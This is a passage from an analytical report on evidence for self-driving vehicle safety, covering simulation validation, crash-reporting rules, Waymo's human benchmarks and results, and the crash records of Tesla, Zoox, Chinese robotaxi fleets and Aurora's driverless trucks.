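Generative world models are meant to remove that limit. They learn from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, then generate new scenes that respond to the car's movements. Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos, both from 2025, are examples. The model that Waymo (2026) announced in February builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the other road users or describe a scene in words. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

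Waymo illustrated the announcement with generated scenes but did not report how much they differ from reality. For ordinary streets, engineers could measure this by regenerating a recorded drive and checking whether the perception software detects the same objects in both versions. There is no such recording for the elephant. Genie 3 learned about elephants from ordinary video, which contains no lidar, so the model extrapolated the laser reflections. Stopping for the generated elephant shows that a car can react to something unfamiliar, but not that its lidar would detect a real elephant. Waymo can also convert dashcam videos into simulations, and says this gives the most realistic results because the scene comes from actual footage.

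### What makes a virtual test credible

Regulators call everything that turns a scenario into a test result a toolchain. This includes the models of the car, its sensors and the traffic, and the program that scores the outcome. UN guidance, which the European Union has built into its approval rules, sets five criteria for a toolchain: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to document what the toolchain can and cannot simulate, where its data came from and how skilled its operators are.

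The guidance separates verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares its predictions with physical tests, using measures and tolerances suited to the intended use. A simulator may be valid for motorway cut-ins on a dry road but not for pedestrians in the rain, so approval cannot cover every use of the toolchain.

Small errors in a simulation matter most when the simulated car only narrowly avoids a collision. Suppose it brakes from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) at 8 metres per second squared and passes the test by stopping after 25 metres, 2 metres short of a pedestrian. If the real car brakes at only 7 metres per second squared, one eighth less, it needs almost 29 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h.

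### What test tracks add

Track tests provide the physical measurements needed to validate a simulator. Engineers can measure how long the brakes take to respond, how well the tyres grip on a wet bend, and how low sun or spray affects a camera. They can then run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and compare the results.

A track cannot replace the simulator, because each test takes time and the hazards are usually dummies. Virtual traffic, as in the *Nature* study, lets engineers test more dangerous situations with the car's real brakes, steering and computing delays. But a virtual car reflects no laser pulses, so such a test cannot show whether the lidar would have noticed it. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on the Mcity track. It passed on both skills they tested, one involving a vehicle and one a vulnerable road user. They presented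 this as a demonstration that the method works on real cars, and two skills are far too few to judge the product.

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo similarly rejected basing its own deployment decisions entirely on simulation or entirely on driving.

### Hazards nobody imagined

Simulation can reveal failures that its designers didn't foresee, because familiar elements can combine in new ways. In the 2026 Mcity simulation, Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts during ordinary simulated traffic, a problem nobody had written a test for. The developers fixed it after the Michigan team reported it. Critics are still partly right that a simulation can contain only what somebody thought to put in, since a simulator with no flooded roads can't show how a car would handle one.

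Companies reply that their fleets keep finding new hazards, and Waymo has published a rare measurement of this. Before carrying passengers without a test driver, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions from its road testing in which its car had to respond to another road user. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* reports that the existing scenario database did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent, and that Waymo then added scenarios to fill the gaps.

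Road testing did supply the missing situations, but a systematic search of crash data and driving records had left out a quarter of those the cars soon met. Measuring how much the additions reduced that share would require a new set of events.

Logs also tend to capture common hazards before rare ones. A hazard that arises once in 100 million miles had about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove in 2019, and a 93 per cent chance of appearing in the 271 million rider-only miles it had driven by June 2026. A larger fleet therefore records rarer hazards, but each first encounter happens on a public road, possibly with a passenger on board. World models could simulate some of these hazards before a vehicle encounters them, if someone thinks to request them.

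Self-driving cars can also fail on hazards that any expert would list, such as roadworks. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The simulations may have lacked closures like those, shown the cones too clearly or had too low a pass mark. Outsiders cannot tell which, because companies keep most details of their testing protocols private, as Liu and colleagues point out.

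## Crash statistics from Waymo's driverless cars

Companies in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA, so more is public about their crashes than about their tests. Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so anyone can work out how often they crash. No other driverless fleet has a public record of comparable size.

### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, sets the rules for reporting crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect on 16 June 2025. NHTSA requires a report if the automated driving system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, so a crash still counts if the system switches off just before impact.

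The original order covered almost any contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, under the amended order, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its car if the damage is less than $1,000 and there is no other serious consequence, such as a hospital visit. AAMVA, which represents motor vehicle licensing authorities, pointed out in draft comments that the exemption could hide cases where the driverless car failed to notice an approaching vehicle and move out of its way. Waymo says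 it must still report every crash with an alleged injury. If so, the change does not affect its injury figures.

The order does not require companies to report mileage, and crash counts mean little without it. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California had recorded 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in 2026 by 19 November, and that Waymo's cars were in 536 of them, or 94 per cent. How Waymo compares with the other companies depends on its share of the driving. Its crash rate was less than half that of the others combined if it drove 97 per cent of the autonomous miles in the state, but about 65 per cent higher than theirs if it drove 90 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer because the other companies do not publish comparable mileage, a gap that Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes.

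Crash counts also mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data showed Waymo's crash rate per mile falling.

### Building the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. They then make three other choices that change the estimate.

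A company's crash records count its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is with the number of crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers, rather than the number of crashes. In 2022, Americans had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet that drove exactly like the average person would seem to crash almost 1.8 times as often if its crashed vehicles were compared with the number of crashes.

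Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises the human injury rate by 47 per cent. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or crashes in which an airbag deploys.

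Finally, they reweight the benchmark by location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile and a taxi service spends much of its time there. Waymo divides each area into small map cells and calculates

$$B = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the human crash rate in cell $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If Waymo drove 80 per cent of its miles in a district with 6 human crashes per million miles and 20 per cent in a district with 2, the benchmark would be 5.2, even if most people drove in the quieter one.

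Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of who caused them and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which its car was waiting in a legal parking space or nothing touched its car, because police data do not count such vehicles either. If a Waymo car caused two other cars to collide but touched neither, the crash would not appear in these rates.

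### Results to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures cover all 271.3 million of its rider-only miles. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages the company publishes:

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

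The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the benchmark as exact. Waymo had three serious crashes over this distance, against an expected 58. A fleet with a long-run average of 8.8 would have three or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time, and a fleet with an average of 0.6 would have three or more also 2.5 per cent of the time. Those averages are 15 per cent and 1 per cent of 58, so the range for the reduction is 85 to 99 per cent.

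An error in the benchmark would shift the whole range. If the true human figure were 29 serious crashes instead of 58, the reduction would be 90 per cent, with a range of about 70 to 98. The count of three is also uncertain, because Waymo confirms a serious injury from the police report and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would double the count and cut the reduction to about 90 per cent.

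The results by city show how much depends on the benchmark:

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate does not vary much between cities, but the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco is therefore mostly due to the high crash rate of human drivers there. Against the Los Angeles benchmark, the same cars would show a 73 per cent reduction.

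Waymo also reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, meaning its cars had none in those cities. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so the result there is strong evidence that the cars are safer. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and even cars that were no safer would have had none by luck roughly one time in seven.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

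The reduction also varies by type of crash. For crashes that injured someone, the largest groups were:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
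| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers, so the reduction is smaller for them than for injury crashes overall. An earlier Waymo release also showed a smaller reduction for this type, with 57 such crashes against 102 expected, or 44 per cent fewer.

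This is probably because a car can avoid running into the vehicle ahead but can do much less about the vehicle behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separated these two kinds of crash in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS. In two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo's cars ran into another vehicle 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. The first result rests on only two crashes, but its 95 per cent range implies a reduction of at least 63 per cent. The second is just short of statistical significance.

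In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found the same imbalance without using mileage. Jang compared the mix of crash types in federal reports from every driverless-car company with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. When one human driver rear-ends another, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio for human drivers is one to one. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, other vehicles struck them about eight times as often as they struck other vehicles.

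That ratio would also fall if driverless cars braked abruptly and so got hit more often, even if they ran into other cars as often as people do. But Teoh and colleagues found no sign that Waymo's cars get hit from behind more often per mile than human drivers do. Needless braking could still cause some of the crashes that remain.

### Crash reports and insurance claims

Two earlier studies with Waymo's involvement measured safety in different ways. Kusano and colleagues used the crash-report method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles. According to the summary in Waymo's *New Study*, they found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo credits the intersection result largely to its cars detecting drivers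 who run red lights, and warns that the serious-injury result is based on a small number of events.

The findings have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, reported an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes, close to the current 82 per cent. Peer reviewers checked the method in these papers but have not checked the newer figures that Waymo calculates with it.

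The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the other study, which used liability claims instead of crash reports. A liability claim is a demand for payment for harm that a driver allegedly caused someone else, so claims give some indication of who was responsible, which crash rates do not. They also don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the study's extension to 25.3 million miles in four cities. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

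Human Progress, quoting a summary of the study, gives the counts:

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72–99% |

The ranges are wide because the counts are small, and they again treat the baseline as exact. Both injury claims were still open, so Waymo might still have turned out not to be liable for them. Claims are an imperfect guide to fault because an insurer may pay for other reasons, as Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, acknowledged to NBC Bay Area. Claims data also leave out crashes for which nobody claimed.

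Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, though Waymo's staff helped to produce both. Under-reporting to the police cannot explain the gap in insurance claims, nor can the size of settlements explain the gap in airbag deployments.

### An analysis from outside the company

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because so much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study is the most thorough such evaluation so far. It covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It isn't wholly independent, since Teoh and Kidd, who wrote it, had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies, and it relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

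Waymo raises the human figures to allow for unreported crashes, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed the driverless-car crashes that a person would not have reported. They began with 1,692 federal records from all companies and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents with a person driving and things that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. For the remaining 736, the three researchers read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted all of them. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

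The result depends on this filtering. Before the last step, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates directly would make Waymo's crash rate look over 80 per cent higher. After the last step, Waymo's rate was 1.28, 68 per cent lower than the human rate, with a 95 per cent range of 60 to 75. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

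Judging crashes by their descriptions is subjective, and the companies write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to interpret such descriptions and found that the wording can mislead. In 26 severe crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the description in only 7 of them. Descriptions also often left out facts that the company had entered elsewhere in the report, such as police involvement or an airbag deployment.

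These problems probably don't overturn the IIHS result. Teoh and colleagues treated every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable, regardless of its description. When Jang applied a similar test of what a reasonable person would report, the model classed 26.8 per cent of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be about 60 per cent below the human rate.

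The mileage is harder for outsiders to check. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes would match its own benchmark only if its cars had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The study found no reduction in crashes with cyclists, but there were only three, so the data are consistent with anything from a 62 per cent reduction to a rate more than three times the human one. Waymo's later count of nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected is more informative.

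### How far the choice of benchmark matters

The dispute over benchmarks is clearest in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS puts it at 1.27. The under-reporting adjustment explains some of the difference, and geography probably explains much of the rest. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. The official traffic estimates are also questionable. The estimate for the San Francisco region rose by 29 per cent in a single year, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may reflect an error or a change in state reporting.

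Waymo's reweighting is the more sensible approach for a taxi service in the dense parts of a city, but Waymo's injury rates are lower than those of human drivers even without it. The least favourable comparison available for Waymo uses its latest injury rates, which include every alleged injury, and the IIHS human rates, which include only injuries in police records and average in the quiet suburbs. Waymo's rate is still 47 per cent lower in San Francisco, 50 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 58 per cent lower in Phoenix and 63 per cent lower in Austin. The choice of benchmark mainly affects the size of the reductions, which are probably larger than these figures.

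Another criticism is that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it is measuring how its cars affect safety on the roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

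Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars with professional drivers, in this case human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while its rival Cruise, which has since closed, had a much higher one. The comparison covered only about a million Waymo miles, so it is an early indication. Cruise's much higher crash rate shows that Waymo's record can't be assumed to apply to other companies.

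### Newer cars, easier roads and empty seats

Waymo's cars are newer than most vehicles on the road, and modern safety equipment prevents some crashes whoever is driving. The Swiss Re study therefore also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo (2024), its cars had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars, and 88 and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Drivers of the newer cars would have had roughly 64 property claims and 20 injury claims, compared with Waymo's 9 and 2. The age of the cars explains only a small part of the gap. The comparison does not isolate maintenance, but poor maintenance could explain the rest only if it caused most crashes by human drivers.

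Another objection is that the cars avoid hard conditions. The benchmark accounts for the most obvious cases by excluding freeways and using data from the cities where the cars operate, none of which gets much snow. The results therefore don't apply to freeways or icy roads.

Time of day is harder to allow for, because the traffic data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may drive more at night, when human crash rates are higher, which would make the benchmark unfair to Waymo. They may also cope less well with darkness, but nobody can tell without mileage by time of day. A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang discusses, found that automated vehicles crashed 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn and dusk in matched conditions, but it is weak evidence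 about Waymo because it mixed driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance.

Road speed probably favours Waymo in the IIHS comparison, because slower crashes hurt fewer people. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, although the human records often lacked the speed limit. Reweighting by map cell reduces this problem in Waymo's own figures, but it cannot correct for a car that picks the quieter of two streets in the same cell. Route choice might also partly explain Jang's finding that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers.

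Empty cars are the biggest of these problems. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but in the IIHS study 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent when the car was occupied. If the empty cars had carried people and had the same share of injury crashes as the occupied ones, the 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 74 per cent. Jang, using reports from all companies, attributes to empty cars about 42 per cent of the difference in the share of crashes that injure someone. That figure does not cover how often crashes happen.

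Waymo's best reply is the airbag figure, because its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes, and deployments in Waymo's own cars fell by 95 per cent. The airbag comparison also doesn't adjust for under-reporting, so it is probably the fairest single measure of how much less often the cars have violent crashes.

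Crash rates leave out near misses and illegal manoeuvres that hurt nobody, so a car can enter a closed freeway lane or pass a stopped school bus without affecting them. The rates also cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The Tucson news article *Data* describes the only death in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them and fled. Under Waymo's counting rules, this is a fatal crash regardless of who was to blame.

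## Records of other robotaxis, driverless trucks and buses

Few operators besides Waymo publish both their crashes and their miles. NHTSA analyst Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 crashes in the agency's reports with an automated driving system engaged, in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Another NHTSA analyst, Espeland (2026), notes in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that such statistics are descriptive and don't support safety claims.

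The counts also include crashes that no driver in the automated vehicle's place could have prevented. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes one from February 2026, in which a pickup truck rear-ended a robotaxi waiting at a red light in Austin. The robotaxi belonged to Avride, a small operator in Texas.

### Tesla's private cars

Tesla runs its software in private cars with the owner supervising, in robotaxis with an employee on board as a safety monitor, and in robotaxis with nobody supervising. The figures for each measure different things:

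| Supervision | Period | Reported crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at the wheel | Jan–Sept 2026 | 950 (airbag crashes only) | No matching figure | – |
| Safety monitor | July–Nov 2025 | 9 | About 500,000 | 18 |
| Nobody | 22 Jan–Sept 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | 12 |

The first and last rows come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) by Motorhead, a critic of Tesla who works from NHTSA's reports. Motorhead found that airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged rose from about 350 in the first nine months of 2025 to 950 in the same months of 2026. More cars also used the system, but Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

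City driving made up 42 per cent of the miles in Tesla's October 2026 report on Full Self-Driving (FSD), up from 36 per cent eleven months earlier. That shift explains little of the rise in the crash rate. If city miles were three times as dangerous as highway miles, the shift would raise the rate by only about 7 per cent. Airbag crashes on highways also rose by 160 per cent.

Tesla says that cars using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. FSD does a larger share of its driving on highways, which makes it look safer, but this cannot account for a ninefold gap. If city miles are three times as dangerous as highway miles, and Americans drive two thirds of their miles off the highway, a system as safe as the average driver would appear about 20 per cent safer.

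Other differences are harder to measure. The most important is that the owner is there to correct the software's mistakes. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and owners can switch the system off when weather or traffic looks difficult. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas NHTSA's limit is 30 seconds, so a crash in which the driver took control ten seconds before impact would be in the federal count but not in Tesla's.

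The federal counts also have gaps. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report three more fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). Some manufacturers do not know about crashes involving their own vehicles. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, so a ranking of carmakers by reported crashes would probably make Tesla look worse than it is.

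### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in the front passenger seat. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. By January 2026 the total had reached 14, including two crashes with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Motorhead now counts 19 crashes involving monitored cars.

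Jacobs's comparison is unfair to Tesla in two ways. The human figure counts crashes, and counting crashed vehicles instead raises it to about one every 300,000 miles. Tesla's nine crashes also include an animal strike and a bump while reversing, which few people would report to the police. When the IIHS researchers removed such incidents from Waymo's record, only 17 per cent of the crashes remained. The same share of Tesla's nine would be one or two crashes, putting its rate close to the human one. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because NHTSA had stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes by then. A rate near the human one would still be poor for a car with a trained employee ready to intervene.

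A better comparison is with Waymo's record before that filtering, which was 7.4 reported crashes per million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Tesla's driverless cars had 12 per million. That rate is based on only 24 crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 18, and the mileage is uncertain too. Even if Tesla's cars had driven all 3.1 million miles in its October safety report by the end of September, the rate would be 7.7. Waymo was also reporting under the stricter rules for most of its period. Tesla's cars therefore probably have more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's did, but how many more is unclear.

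The injury figures point the other way. Motorhead mentions only one injury crash among the 24, in September, which involved a hospital visit. This is probably the crash described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider later said they had sought medical care. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about six injury crashes in two million miles. If Tesla had only one, its driverless cars may already hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do, which does not fit the title of Motorhead's article. However, the sample is tiny, and a crash can't injure occupants if the car is empty.

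In some of these crashes, a remote employee was driving instead of the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two, in which one car hit a metal fence and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. These details became public only after Tesla stopped asking NHTSA to redact its robotaxi reports. Motorhead has since found five such crashes, three of them after driverless service began. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. Tesla marked its system as engaged in all five. Leaving these crashes out would make the software look better at avoiding collisions, but it would also hide times when the software got stuck and needed a driver.

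The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reported that 45 were registered in Texas. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four crashes in driverless taxi service happened at about 5 mph or less, and that both injury crashes happened during high-speed tests with a test driver. Without separate mileage for the Cybercab, nobody outside Tesla can calculate its crash rate.

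### Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in 2026, after NHTSA exempted its purpose-built vehicle from rules written for cars with driver's controls. Zoox has to report crashes but publishes no mileage data comparable with Waymo's. Its crash count also includes test vehicles. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* lists three Zoox crashes in June and July 2026, all at 7 mph or less. Two involved converted Toyota Highlanders, which Zoox uses for testing, and one involved the vehicle that carries the public.

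Robotaxis in China have driven long distances, but their crash records are mostly private. Baidu publishes the total distance and number of rides for Apollo Go, while Pony.ai and WeRide publish fleet sizes and revenue. Companies report crashes to the local authorities, but no Chinese agency releases the individual reports as NHTSA does. Baidu said in 2025 that an airbag deployed in its cars about once every 10 million kilometres, but it did not publish the underlying cases or a rate for human drivers on the same streets.

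The public knows only about incidents that somebody filmed or the police announced. A Pony.ai car caught fire beside a Beijing road in May 2025 with nobody in it. That August, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, but the passenger was unhurt. In the spring of 2026, a system failure stopped about a hundred Apollo Go cars in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. An outage like that can disable many cars at once without affecting the crash rate.

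Most of Apollo Go's crashes have probably never become public. Its cars have driven about 242 million miles, some of them with safety operators. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have had about 160 crashes in which someone was hurt over that distance, but news reports describe only a handful. Apollo Go's cars could instead be far safer than Waymo's, but that is much less likely.

### What Aurora's clean record is worth

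Aurora (2026) reported in July that its trucks had driven hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". The total was nearly 440,000 miles at the end of June and had passed 500,000 by 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aurora’s Driverless Ambition Meets Wall Street Shrug*.

Human truck drivers would probably have had a clean record over that distance too. National Safety Council's *Large Trucks* gives 35 trucks in injury crashes for every 100 million miles that large trucks drove in 2023. For fatal crashes, IIHS's *Large trucks* gives 1.3. The last column below uses the zero-failure rule, which requires about three times the average distance between events:

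| Trucks in crashes | Human rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 440,000 miles | Expected in 500,000 miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an injury | 35 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 8.6 million |
| With a death | 1.3 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 230 million |

A truck with an average human driver would have an 84 per cent chance of covering 500,000 miles without an injury crash, and a system ten times as dangerous would have about a 17 per cent chance. Aurora's record is therefore what one would expect from an ordinary truck, and it rules out only a very dangerous system.

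Even the 0.18 rate is probably too high for a comparison with Aurora. The National Safety Council counts every truck above 10,000 pounds, including delivery trucks in cities, while Aurora drives mainly on interstates, which are the safest roads. If the right rate were half as high, Aurora would need 17 million clean miles. When Aurora announced software that could handle rain, fog and heavy wind, it disclosed that bad weather of all kinds had restricted its driverless trucks in Texas about 40 per cent of the time in 2025. The miles driven before that software was introduced are therefore little evidence of how safely the trucks drive in those conditions.

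Aurora's claim also covers only the crashes it "attributed" to its own system, while the human rates include every crash, whoever caused it. A crash in which another driver hit an Aurora truck would not count against Aurora's record. Aurora could remove the ambiguity by publishing all its crashes alongside its mileage, as Waymo does.

The shortage of miles may not last. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) puts Aurora's fleet at just over 20 driverless trucks built or in service, with 20 more due each week from early December. Aurora says each truck averages more than 225,000 miles a year. At that rate, 20 trucks would take nearly two years to drive 8.6 million miles, but the 200 that Aurora wants by the end of 2026 would take about ten weeks. Driving enough miles to judge deaths would take 200 trucks five years, but would take the 30,000 that Aurora hopes to run by 2030 less than two weeks.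 At the human rate, that larger fleet would also be in nearly 90 fatal crashes a year.

Other American operators have less evidence of safety. According to Lockridge, Kodiak says its trucks complete the run between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, and it plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026. A run without a takeover is encouraging, but it is a much weaker test of safety than a crash rate over millions of miles.

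### Mass, distance and the hard shoulder

A self-driving truck has to detect hazards further ahead than a self-driving car does. At 67 mph, a loaded truck that begins to brake after 0.3 seconds needs about 120 metres to stop on a dry road, compared with about 73 metres for a car. If a wet surface cuts the truck's deceleration to 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs nearly 190 metres. Swerving is a poor alternative because a sharp turn can roll the truck or fold the trailer against the cab.

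A truck's mass makes the crashes that still happen worse for everyone else. If a 36-tonne truck at 67 mph hits a stationary 1.8-tonne car and the two move on together, the car's speed jumps by 64 mph and the truck's falls by 3 mph. If another 1.8-tonne car hit it instead, each car's speed would change by about 34 mph. A crash rate that is acceptable for robotaxis could therefore be far too high for trucks.

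Trucks also have fewer good places to stop. A robotaxi in trouble can often pull up at a kerb in slow traffic, but a truck on an interstate usually has only the shoulder, a few feet from vehicles travelling at full speed. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to set out three warning triangles, the furthest about 200 feet behind it on a divided highway. A driverless truck has nobody to place them. In October 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, granted a five-year exemption that lets operators of Level 4 trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

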